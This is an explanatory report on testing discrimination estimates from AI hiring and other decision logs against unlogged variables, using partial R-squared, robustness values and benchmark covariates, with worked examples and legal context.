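# Testing discrimination estimates from AI decision logs against missing variables: what benchmarking on observed covariates can show

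## The discrimination audit and the problem of missing variables

A discrimination audit of an AI system examines whether the system's decisions differ between groups, such as women and men, and how much of the difference remains after the auditor accounts for people's other characteristics. The audited systems screen job applicants, score borrowers or approve benefits. Auditors often have to work from the deployment log, which records a live system's decisions and some of the inputs behind them.

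Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 90% of U.S. employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They obtained records from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Each application's record includes the gameplay features, score, recommendation, date, position and employer, as well as race for the roughly 40% of applicants who reported it. The vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants.

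Other logs record much less about each candidate. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the hiring service of Barcelona's city council, where analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The log contains about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. It includes sex, age, country of origin, education level, sector and salary band, but not candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men made the shortlist. The log doesn't show whether the men had more relevant experience, so Galdón-Clavell presents the gaps as differences in outcome and signs of risk, without attributing them to the platform, the analysts or the pool of candidates.

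An auditor who finds a gap in decisions between groups cannot list everything that might explain it. The auditor can, however, calculate how strong a missing variable would have to be to produce the whole gap, then compare that strength with the strength of a variable in the log. Statisticians call this comparison benchmarking.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to read résumés and decide which applicants advance to an interview. Its log covers 10,000 applications, half of them from women. For each application, the log records the decision (Y, which is 1 if the applicant advanced and 0 if not), the applicant's sex (the group indicator, D), and four covariates (X): years of experience, whether the applicant has a certificate that the job advertisement lists as required, a test score, and region. The system counts a missing certificate heavily against an applicant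 but does not automatically reject them, so some people advance without one.

The system read the résumé text before every decision, but the company did not keep that text, so it is an unlogged input. Anything in it that affected the decision, such as a history of supervising staff, is a missing variable (Z) for the auditor.

The log gives these figures:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the certificate | 60% | 40% |
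| Advanced, among holders | 58% | 52% |
| Advanced, among non-holders | 38% | 32% |
| Advanced, overall | 50% | 40% |

The raw gap is 10 percentage points, but among people with the same certificate status it is 6. The other 4 points arise because the certificate goes with a 20-point higher chance of advancing, and men are 20 points more likely to hold it (20 × 0.20 = 4). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that men and women are alike on the other three covariates and that those covariates are unrelated to the certificate. The gap adjusted for all four covariates is then still 6 points.

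### What regression adjustment does

A table is enough to adjust for one yes-or-no covariate. With several covariates, some of them continuous, too few people fall in each cell, so auditors use regression. A linear regression of the decision on group and covariates gives each variable a weight, called its coefficient, using the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The coefficient on the group indicator is the adjusted gap. Because the decision is either 1 or 0, it can be read as a difference in percentage points.

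People usually say that regression "holds constant" the other variables. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for U.S. judges, gives the phrase a precise meaning in three steps. The analyst first predicts the decision from the covariates alone and keeps the errors, which are the part of the decision that the covariates do not explain. The analyst then does the same for group membership, and finally regresses the first set of errors on the second. The slope equals the group coefficient from the full regression. The adjusted gap therefore relates the parts of the decision and of group membership that the covariates leave unexplained, and the strength of a missing variable also depends on what the covariates leave unexplained.

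Adjustment can change a finding greatly. The same guide uses salary data on 1,715 men and women from a sex-discrimination suit against the New York Times, settled in 1978. Men earned $10,979 more than women on average. After adjustment for years of experience, the difference was $1,675, with a standard error of $1,435, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An overall figure can also hide gaps. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and Galdón-Clavell found the difference statistically insignificant. But at the earlier shortlisting stage, 11.87% of men and 9.00% of women were selected for full-time jobs, while the two rates for part-time jobs were close.

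Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) note in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers have used this kind of adjustment, which they call "benchmark analysis", to study discrimination in lending, employment, housing, health care and criminal justice. In this report, "benchmarking" refers to a later step, taken after the adjusted gap has been estimated and someone objects that a variable is missing.

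### What a missing variable does to the gap

Suppose the company had never logged the certificate. The auditor would then report a gap of 10 points and have no way of knowing that 4 of them came from certificates. Those 4 points are omitted-variable bias: the difference between the group coefficient estimated without a variable and the one that the auditor would obtain with it. (Whether the second coefficient is the right one to want depends on which kind of discrimination the audit is about.)

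The résumé text may hide something similar. A missing variable biases the adjusted gap only if it is a confounder, meaning that it is related to both the decision and group among people who are alike on the logged covariates. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of prosecutors deciding whether to charge people after an arrest. If the prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never received, and such statements are more common in the files of white suspects, the researcher's estimate of racial discrimination will be biased. If the statements were equally common and equally favorable in both groups, leaving them out would not bias the estimate.

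In *Making sense of sensitivity*, the main source for this method, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) summarize the bias from a confounder as its "impact times its imbalance". Impact is the difference in decisions associated with the missing variable, among people of the same sex with the same logged covariates. It need not be causal. Imbalance is the difference between men and women in how much of the variable they have, again among people with the same logged covariates. If applicants who have supervised staff advance 20 percentage points more often, and the share who have done so is 15 percentage points higher among men than among women, the bias is 20 × 0.15 = 3 points, which accounts for half of the adjusted gap of 6 points. With an impact of 30 points and an imbalance of 20 percentage points, the bias is 6 points and accounts for the whole gap.

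The bias can also make a gap look too small, so a missing variable does not automatically support the company's defense. If the women in the log had more supervisory experience than the men, and the system rewarded it, the true gap between comparable applicants would exceed 6 points. The National Academies guide makes the same point about a pay case in which nobody has data on skill but women are known to be more skilled on average. An expert may then reasonably treat the measured pay gap as a conservative estimate.

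Collecting more records does not reduce the bias from a missing variable. In the example, 10,000 applications give a 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap of roughly 4.3 to 7.7 points. A million applications of the same kind would narrow it to about 5.8 to 6.2. If supervisory experience accounts for 3 of the 6 points, the gap the auditor wants to estimate is 3 points, which lies outside both intervals. *sensemakr*, a tutorial by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett for the software that carries out the method, explains that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, while the bias stays the same. This matters more for AI systems than for most subjects of regression analysis, because their logs easily run to hundreds of thousands of rows, and readers can mistake a tiny standard error for strong evidence.

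### Partial R-squared

Impact and imbalance are easy to interpret when the missing variable is a yes-or-no one, such as whether an applicant has supervised staff. But much of what a résumé conveys, such as the clarity of its writing, has no natural unit. On a scale with twice as many points, the impact per point halves and the imbalance doubles, so saying that the missing variable "would need an impact of 10" is meaningless unless the scale is specified. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore express both impact and imbalance as partial R-squared, which has no units.

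Ordinary R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of variables accounts for, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Partial R-squared is the share of the variation left after other variables are accounted for that one further variable explains:

partial R² = (R² with the variable − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

In the example, a regression of the decision on sex, experience, test score and region has an R-squared of 0.20. Adding the certificate raises it to 0.24. The certificate therefore explains 0.04 of the remaining 0.80, so its partial R-squared with the decision is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, or 5%. Taking the square root gives a partial correlation of about 0.22.

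A variable's relation with group is measured the same way, with sex in place of the decision. Experience, test score and region explain none of the variation in sex, since men and women are alike on them, while the certificate explains 4%. Each variable therefore has two such numbers, one for the decision and one for group, and one can be high while the other is close to zero. For example, a test that the system weighs heavily is a strong predictor of the decision, but it isn't a confounder if men and women do equally well on it.

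A variable with percentages as small as these can still change the estimated gap. The certificate, with 5% on one side and 4% on the other, moved the gap by 4 points out of 10. According to the National Academies guide, R-squared also tends to be low when the outcome has only two values, because few predictions come close to 0 or 1. An R-squared of 0.24 therefore doesn't show that the auditor's regression is bad, but it does mean that 76% of the variation in decisions remains unexplained, and a missing variable could account for some of that.

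### How strong, and how plausible

The auditor cannot measure the missing variable, so they can only reason about it. This reasoning is called sensitivity analysis, and Cinelli and Hazlett divide it into two steps. The analyst first works out how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, then asks whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

The first part is calculation. An analyst can use the adjusted gap, its standard error and the sample size to compute which pairs of partial R-squared values would bring the gap to zero. The robustness value summarizes these pairs in one number. The calculation requires no knowledge of hiring, and two competent analysts with the same log will agree on the result.

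They may well disagree on the second part. The log doesn't show how strongly supervisory experience, or anything else in the résumé text, is related to sex and to the decision. Judging that takes outside knowledge about the applicants, the job and how the system works. Without that judgment the calculation is inconclusive, because a large enough hypothetical confounder could erase any gap. U.S. courts have taken a similar view of the burden of proof. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), which the National Academies guide cites, a federal appeals court held that a defendant who challenges a regression for omitting a factor must show that including it would weaken the disparity, not just that it is missing.

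The reasoning goes back to the 1950s dispute over smoking and lung cancer, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inborn trait might dispose people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009). According to Zwahlen's *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (2009), they started from a risk about nine times higher among smokers, calculated how much more common the unknown factor would have to be among smokers than among others to explain this, and argued that no one could suggest a candidate.

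An auditor of a résumé screener can seldom argue that way, because the whole résumé is missing from the log and many things in it could matter. Benchmarking is an attempt to carry out the second part of the argument anyway. The auditor may not know whether a partial R-squared of 6% is large for something in a résumé, but may be willing to say that nothing in the text is likely to matter more than the certificate, which the advertisement required and the log contains. The certificate then serves as the benchmark covariate, and the auditor calculates how far a missing variable of the same strength could move the gap.

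In the example, adjusting for the certificate reduced the raw gap by 4 points, leaving 6. A second variable just like it would plausibly leave some of that 6, so suppose the audit report states that a missing variable as strong as the certificate could not explain the gap. What can the auditor, or anyone who has to act on the report, conclude from that statement?

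## Defining the estimate and listing what the logs lack

What the comparison with the certificate can show depends first on what the auditor wants the 6-point gap to measure. To tell whether a missing variable is a confounder, the auditor needs to know which estimate its omission would bias. Discrimination audits usually try to estimate one of two quantities. The direct effect is how much the decision would change if only the group signal the system receives changed, for instance if a woman's résumé carried a man's name. The unjustified disparity is the gap in decisions between people from different groups who are alike on the factors that may legitimately count.

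These targets correspond roughly to the two main doctrines of U.S. discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended.

### One résumé feature, two targets

Suppose some of the résumés in the invented example show a career break, which the log does not record. Among people with the same logged covariates, women are 10 percentage points more likely than men to have had a break, and the system advances people with a break 20 percentage points less often. Career breaks then account for 2 of the 6 points (20 × 0.10).

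The career break is a confounder for an auditor who wants the direct effect. Changing the name on a woman's résumé from Maria to Mario would leave the break in place, so the system would still penalize it. If nothing else in the résumé text matters, the direct effect is 4 points, and the measured gap of 6 points overstates it.

Whether to adjust for breaks when estimating the unjustified disparity depends on the job. If people who have taken breaks do the work as well as anyone else, a break is not a legitimate reason to turn someone down. The disparity between equally suitable men and women is then the full 6 points, and the penalty for breaks contributes to it. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, because group influences it and it influences the decision. It is also a proxy, an input that carries information about group membership and through which group can influence the decision.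 Adjusting for it would wrongly reduce the estimate from 6 points to 4.

If the job involves managing staff, by contrast, supervisory experience is a legitimate reason to prefer one applicant over another, so the auditor would want to adjust for it under either target.

The missing variable (Z) can be anything the system used apart from the group signal when an audit estimates the direct effect, but only something that ought to count in the decision when it estimates the unjustified disparity. A company that answers an audit by pointing to "the rest of the résumé" has therefore offered a possible defense against a finding of direct effect. To answer a finding of unjustified disparity, it must also explain what in the résumé bears on the job.

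### The direct effect and subset ignorability

The effect of race or sex itself is hard to define because nobody can change a person's race or sex and leave the rest of their life as it was. Gaebler and colleagues instead study the effect of race or sex as the decision-maker perceives it. In their example, the signal a prosecutor sees is the mention of race in the police report, and a hypothetical experiment would swap "white" and "Black" at random. For a résumé screener, the signal includes the name and pronouns. Membership in a women's engineering society is harder to classify because it indicates sex and may also be a qualification. The auditor has to decide whether to treat it as part of the signal or as a qualification before estimating anything.

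Each application has two potential decisions: Y(man), which the system would make if the résumé signaled a man, and Y(woman), which it would make if the same résumé signaled a woman. The log holds only one of them. The direct effect is the average of Y(man) − Y(woman) over everyone who reached this decision. Gaebler and colleagues prove that an auditor can estimate it from the log under a condition they call subset ignorability:

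Y(d) ⊥ D | X, M = 1

Here d stands for either group, M = 1 marks the people who reached this decision, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The formula means that among people who reached this decision and have the same logged covariates, group is unrelated to the potential decisions.

Unlogged career breaks violate the condition. Among applicants who hold the certificate and match on every other logged covariate, women are more likely than men to have had a break. The women would therefore advance less often even if all the résumés carried men's names. Their potential decisions differ from the men's for a reason other than the signal of sex.

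When the condition holds, the women's rate of advancing within each set of people with identical covariates shows how often the men would have advanced with women's names, and vice versa. The auditor averages the gaps between the two rates, weighting them by each set's share of all applicants. In the example, the gap is the same with or without the certificate, so the average is also 6. The regression-adjusted gap approximates this average.

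The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that every set contains both women and men. If only men applied with a certain combination of covariates, the log has no women to compare them with, so the auditor has to exclude those men and report a result for the remaining applicants. The auditor can check overlap in the log, but can't confirm subset ignorability from any log, however large, because that condition concerns decisions the system never made.

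Subset ignorability doesn't require earlier decisions to have been fair. Gaebler and colleagues wrote partly in response to researchers who had argued that data on arrested people cannot reveal discrimination if the arrests were discriminatory. Their answer relies on the fact that the arrest and the police report come before the prosecutor reads the file. If the prosecutor uses only the report, the suspect's criminal history and the stated race, a researcher who has all three can estimate discrimination in charging, however biased the arrests were.

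The estimate is narrow because it treats a slanted police report as a given fact about the case and leaves out everyone the police chose not to arrest. Gaebler and colleagues contrast it with a total effect, which would also count an arrested suspect who would not have been arrested if perceived as white. In hiring, an auditor could find no direct effect in résumé screening even though the company had shown its job advertisement mostly to men.

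A discrimination estimate has no natural starting point. Starting at the arrest leaves out the decision to stop someone, and starting at the stop leaves out the decision to patrol that neighborhood. Auditors should therefore name the decision their estimate covers, such as "résumé screening, among people who completed an application".

### Disparities that adjustment can hide

An auditor who wants the direct effect should adjust for everything the system used apart from the group signal. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain why adjusting for all of these variables gives wrong answers about unjustified disparities. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact claims. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion. This shut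 out many Black employees, and the Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap because it would have compared people with the same schooling, even though the employees were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

Adjusting for a factor that should not count can hide a disparity, a problem the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. The certificate in the invented example may be such a factor. If holders do the job no better than other applicants, the 4 points that adjustment removed belong in the estimate, and the unjustified disparity is 10 points instead of 6. The certificate may instead be worth something, but less than the system assumes. If the difference in job performance warrants an advantage of 5 points where the system gives 20, only 1 of the 4 points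 is justified (20 × 0.05), and the unjustified disparity is 9 points.

Included-variable bias is one reason the targets match legal doctrines only roughly. Jung and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighborhoods. An analysis that adjusted for neighborhood would find no racial gap, even if the lender had chosen the neighborhoods to exclude Black borrowers. That intent makes the practice disparate treatment, yet the direct effect of a borrower's perceived race could be zero.

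Ayres suggested keeping doubtful covariates in the regression but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. As Jung and colleagues point out, it is hard to defend any particular cap. Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, uses data on outcomes to work out how much each covariate should count. It has three steps:

1. Using every available covariate, including group, estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision-maker cares about, such as repaying a loan or performing well if hired.
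2. Regress the decision on group and that estimate alone. The group coefficient now compares people with the same predicted outcome.
3. Calculate how far the result could move if the estimate in step 1 is wrong because decision-makers had relevant information that the records lack.

Jung and colleagues justify including group in the first step by citing research on criminal records, which has found that women reoffend less often than men with similar histories. A model that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk, and the second step would then compare women with men who were in fact riskier.

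They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk (pat down) someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were therefore about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians.

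A regression that adjusted for all the recorded circumstances reduced that ratio to about 1.2. The risk-adjusted regression, which compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, raised it to about 2. The difference came from covariates such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded as a reason for the stop. These were related to race but did little to predict whether the person had a weapon. The risk-adjusted ratio is higher than the raw one because an estimated 2.7% of the white pedestrians whom officers stopped carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

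Jung and colleagues also built a synthetic version of the data in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race once the other covariates were fixed. A regression on all the covariates correctly found almost no racial difference in treatment. But among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians, and 1.7 times for Hispanic pedestrians. Both results are correct, because the regression compared people with the same covariates rather than people with the same chance of carrying a weapon.

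In the third step, the researchers imagined a yes-or-no fact that officers could see but did not record, such as a suspicious answer to a question. They varied how much it raised the odds of a frisk, how much it raised the odds of finding a weapon, and how common it was in each group. Black and Hispanic pedestrians remained more likely to be frisked than equally risky white pedestrians even when the hidden fact could triple both odds. To check whether tripling was a large enough allowance, the researchers deleted 20 recorded variables from the synthetic data and confirmed that the resulting range still contained the true disparities. In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version of the paper, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues replaced the three assumptions with a single one about the average gap between a person's true and estimated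 risk.

In risk-adjusted regression, unlike in the partial R-squared test, a missing variable matters only if it helps predict the outcome. An unlogged career break that doesn't help predict performance therefore can't explain away the disparity, even if the system penalizes it heavily.

The method suits frisks because they have one clear purpose and the police record whether they found a weapon. It is harder to apply to hiring. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that employers see job performance mainly for the people they hire, and that performance ratings reflect supervision and task assignments as well as ability. A model fitted to past employees may be wrong about the applicants the system rejected. The records can also be hard to join. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told HCAMag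 in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that performance data and screening recommendations usually sit in separate tables. She recommends advancing a small random sample of the applicants the algorithm would reject and tracking how they perform. Without a test like this, an auditor in hiring will usually have to argue from the job's requirements about which factors should count.

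### What deployment logs lack

Once the target is clear, the auditor can list what the log lacks. Some gaps are missing variables of the kind the test requires, which are facts about a person or a decision that the auditor would add to the regression as covariates if they were known. Other gaps leave the log with the wrong decision, group label or set of people, and no assumption about the strength of the missing variable Z can correct those errors.

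| Gap in the log | Problem for the auditor | Does the missing-variable test address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free text and attachments | The system used information that the auditor cannot adjust for | Yes |
| Retrieved or third-party data, such as a credit report | The same, and the source may have changed since | Yes |
| Model version, prompt and threshold at the time | People who faced different rules look comparable | Yes, if the groups faced different rules |
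| Human overrides | The logged decision may not be the one the person received | Only for information that the human used |
| People filtered out earlier | The log covers only those who got through | Not for discrimination at the earlier stage |
| Missing or guessed group labels | Some people drop out, and others land in the wrong group | No |

Free text is the most familiar gap in the logs, but adjusting for it needs care when the target is the direct effect. A résumé contains the group signal, such as the applicant's name, as well as the qualifications. If the company later recovers the text and the auditor adjusts for all of it, the regression will remove part of the effect the auditor wanted to measure.

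The log in the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues has the opposite problem. It contains the gameplay features, so the researchers had every input to the score, but they had no outside measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models identified good employees. They could therefore establish that recommendation rates differed by race, but not whether the differences were justified. A log that holds every input the system used can thus still be inadequate for the second target.

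The model version, prompt and threshold are easy to overlook because they describe the system rather than the applicant. Suppose the invented company raised its passing score in July, and women tended to apply later in the year than men. Women would then advance less often over the year, even if the system treated men and women who applied in the same month alike. The threshold change is a confounder for the direct effect, and an auditor who knows when it happened can remove the bias by adjusting for application date.

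The pymetrics data show how much an estimate can depend on which decision rule applicants faced. The vendor built models for individual clients, and the records cover 555 of them. Under U.S. regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, a group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Every racial group passed when all positions were pooled. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, the rate for Black applicants fell below the threshold by a statistically significant margin in 10.62% of positions, and those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. An auditor whose log omitted the position would have missed this, so a missing variable can hide a problem as well as exaggerate one.

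When people can override an AI's recommendation, the log may not record the final decision. Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' final choices. They counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation, although some clients saw three color-coded categories or five tiers. None of this biases an estimate of differences in the recommendations, because recruiters acted afterward. But if the audit is about who got an interview, the recruiter's notes are a missing variable, and an unrecorded reversal makes the outcome Y wrong.

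Earlier filtering creates a selection problem. The partial R-squared test cannot estimate discrimination against people who never appear in the log, for the same reasons that apply to arrests and charging. Earlier filters can also create a missing variable at the later stage. Suppose a first screen held women to a higher standard than men. The women who passed would then be stronger than the men on average, possibly in ways the log doesn't record. That unrecorded strength would be the missing variable, and it would make the gap at the second stage look smaller than the true gap between comparable people. The New York weapons figures suggest the same process. Jung and colleagues read the lower rates among Black and Hispanic pedestrians as some evidence that officers had stopped them on weaker grounds.

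Group labels are often the worst gap. The pymetrics records lack race for most applicants and gender for 51.97% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether the vendor could ask. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Ogbanufe (2026), in *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance*, found that the share of applicants with missing demographic data in those audits ranged from under 3% to over 50%. An auditor who drops these applicants gets a result only for those who disclosed their group, and they may differ from the rest. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate total adverse impact because they excluded any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

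Some auditors guess people's missing group labels from their names. The pymetrics researchers had no names and did not try to guess. Wrong guesses usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If the invented company had to infer sex from first names and got 85% of men and 85% of women right, each labeled group would include some people of the other sex. If the mistakes were unrelated to the decision, the raw gap would shrink from 10 points to 7, with 48.5% of supposed men and 41.5% of supposed women advancing. A test of how strong a missing variable must be to erase the gap would then start from a gap that is too small.

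### Which records companies have to keep

Record-keeping law determines some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include résumé screeners, to record events automatically, and requires their providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months. It requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, so a hiring system may be able to comply without logging the résumé text. Bommasani and colleagues write that the high-risk rules would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so an auditor should check which date governs a given log.

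California's employment rules are more useful to an auditor. Since October 1, 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including both the data the systems used and the data they produced.

U.S. federal guidelines from 1978 require employers to keep records that can be used to analyze selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, planned to propose abolishing that duty. The article warns employers against discarding the records even if the duty ends, since they may need them to defend against a lawsuit.

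### Omitted variables in court

U.S. courts do not expect a regression to include every relevant variable. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service relied on a regression of salaries on race, education, tenure and job title. The lower courts rejected it because it left out other variables. The Supreme Court held that an omission normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. It added that some regressions are too incomplete to be admissible, and in *Bickerstaff v. Vassar College* (1999) a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of one that omitted major variables. A benchmark comparison gives a court some basis for judging how much weight a gap deserves despite an omission.

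The legal status of disparate-impact claims is less settled. Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

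In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's reading of the law unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). It argued that courts should presume selection procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. On that view, almost any factor an employer chose could count as legitimate, and an estimate of the unjustified disparity would move toward the direct effect.

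The opinion guides the executive branch, and a later administration can reverse it, as Kim and Eisler (2026) note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. Title VII has not changed, and according to the National Law Review article, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let disparate-impact claims against a vendor of screening software proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. Kim and Eisler argue that the law is better suited to algorithms than to human judgment, and that suits have had little success because plaintiffs cannot get the data.

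## Calculating how strong a missing variable would have to be

After choosing a target and listing what the log lacks, an auditor can calculate how strong the missing information would have to be to erase the measured gap. The calculation needs three numbers from the regression output: the group coefficient, its standard error, and the degrees of freedom (the number of records minus the number of coefficients).

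Suppose the auditor of the invented company wants the direct effect, and the company discovers that it stored two facts from each résumé after all. The first is whether the applicant had taken a career break. Adding this to the regression lowers the gap from 6 points to 4. The second is a score for how well the applicant's skills match the job. The score strongly affects the system's decisions, but men and women do equally well on it, so adding it leaves the gap at 4 points. It does make the estimate more precise, because the regression now explains more of the variation in decisions (R-squared rises from 0.24 to about 0.40).

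The coefficient on D, which equals 1 for women and 0 for men, is now −0.040, with a standard error of 0.008 and close to 10,000 degrees of freedom. The regression still omits the rest of the résumé text.

### From impact and imbalance to partial R-squared

Let Y⊥, D⊥ and Z⊥ be the parts of the decision, group and the missing variable that the logged covariates leave unexplained. If the auditor had Z, the full regression would be

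Y⊥ = τD⊥ + γZ⊥ + error

where τ is the coefficient the auditor wants and γ is the impact of the missing variable. Without Z, the auditor can only regress Y⊥ on D⊥. The slope of that regression is the covariance of Y⊥ and D⊥ divided by the variance of D⊥. Substituting the full regression for Y⊥ gives

estimate = τ + γ × cov(D⊥, Z⊥) / var(D⊥) = τ + γδ

The error term disappears because it is uncorrelated with D⊥. The ratio δ is the imbalance, so the bias is γδ, the impact times the imbalance. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that this result is algebraic and holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning, so the auditor can use it for either target.

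To remove the units, Cinelli and Hazlett use the fact that any regression slope equals a correlation multiplied by a ratio of two standard deviations. They rewrite γ and δ this way and multiply them. The scale of Z cancels, which leaves

|bias| = se × √( df × R²(Y~Z|D,X) × R²(D~Z|X) / (1 − R²(D~Z|X)) )

The terms have the following meanings:

- R²(Y~Z|D,X) is the strength of the missing variable on the decision side. It is the share of the variation in decisions left over after group and the logged covariates that Z would explain.
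- R²(D~Z|X) is its strength on the group side, the share of the leftover variation in group that Z would explain.
- se and df are the standard error and degrees of freedom of the regression the auditor actually ran. Together, se × √df converts the strengths into the units of the coefficient. In the example it is 0.008 × 100 = 0.8.

The two versions give the same bias for supervisory experience, which was 3 points (20 × 0.15) in the earlier calculation. Suppose that 40% of men and 25% of women have supervised staff, and that supervisory experience is unrelated to the logged covariates. Supervisory experience then explains about 5.7% of the leftover variation in decisions and 2.4% of the leftover variation in sex. The formula gives 0.8 × √(0.057 × 0.024 / 0.976) = 0.030, or 3 points.

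The decision side contributes a factor of at most 1 to the formula, but the group side enters as R²/(1 − R²), which grows without limit as R² approaches 1. This is because impact compares people of the same sex, who barely differ on a missing variable that almost determines sex. For those small differences to explain even a modest share of decisions, the impact per unit must be very large, and the imbalance is large as well. In the example, a variable with 2% on the decision side and 50% on the group side produces a bias of 11.3 points, while swapping the percentages produces 8.1 points. Swapping makes little difference when both strengths are small.

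The auditor can try any pair of strengths and see what gap would remain. The table covers the case in which including the missing variable would move the gap toward zero and possibly past it. Negative numbers mean that women advance less often than comparable men.

| Decision-side strength | Group side 1% | Group side 5% | Group side 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.2 points | −2.2 points | −1.3 points |
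| 5% | −2.2 points | +0.1 points | +2.0 points |
| 10% | −1.5 points | +1.8 points | +4.4 points |

### The robustness value

To get the robustness value (RV), the auditor assumes that the missing variable is equally strong on both sides. Setting both strengths to RV and the bias to the size of the estimate gives

RV / √(1 − RV) = |t| / √df

where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Writing f for the right-hand side, squaring and solving for RV gives

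RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = |t| / √df

In the example, t is −5 and f is 5/100 = 0.05, so RV is 4.9%. A missing variable could account for the entire gap if it explained 4.9% of the leftover variation in both sex and decisions, but not if it explained less than 4.9% of each. When f is small, RV is roughly f − f²/2, so a reader can work it out by hand from a published regression table.

If the missing variable is above 4.9% on one side and below it on the other, the robustness value is not enough to judge it, and the auditor has to return to the full formula. Supervisory experience, for example, is at 5.7% on the decision side but 2.4% on the group side, and it removes only 3 of the 4 points.

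An auditor may care about a threshold other than zero. To find how strong a missing variable would have to be to halve the gap to 2 points, the auditor halves f before using the formula and gets 2.5%.

A second version of the robustness value accounts for sampling error by giving the strength at which the 95% confidence interval would just reach zero. The auditor divides the usual significance threshold by the square root of the degrees of freedom and subtracts the result from f. Here that is 0.05 − 1.96/100 = 0.0304, and the same formula then gives 3.0%. A missing variable of that strength on both sides would reduce the gap to 1.57 points, which is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the original estimate is not statistically significant, this version is zero.

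Logs often contain several applications from one person, all listing the same sex. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the method to data like these, in which D varies only between clusters of records. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) adapts it to weighted regressions, which an auditor may need when the company supplies a sample that over-represents some jobs.

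Cinelli and Hazlett decline to name a robustness value high enough to dismiss concerns about missing variables. They argue that even 15% is hardly reassuring when the researcher has a poorly controlled regression and little idea what other factors might be involved. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, describes judging whether a damaging confounder is plausible as one of the hardest parts of a sensitivity analysis.

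### The extreme scenario

Sometimes the auditor can say something about how the missing variable relates to group but nothing about how it relates to decisions. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest assuming the worst on the decision side, namely that missing variables explain all the variation in decisions that the log leaves unexplained. Setting R²(Y~Z|D,X) to 1 in the bias formula gives the group-side strength that would erase the gap:

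R²(D~Z|X) = f² / (1 + f²) = R²(Y~D|X)

The result equals the partial R-squared of group with the decision, which the auditor can read from the original regression. In the example it is 0.25%.

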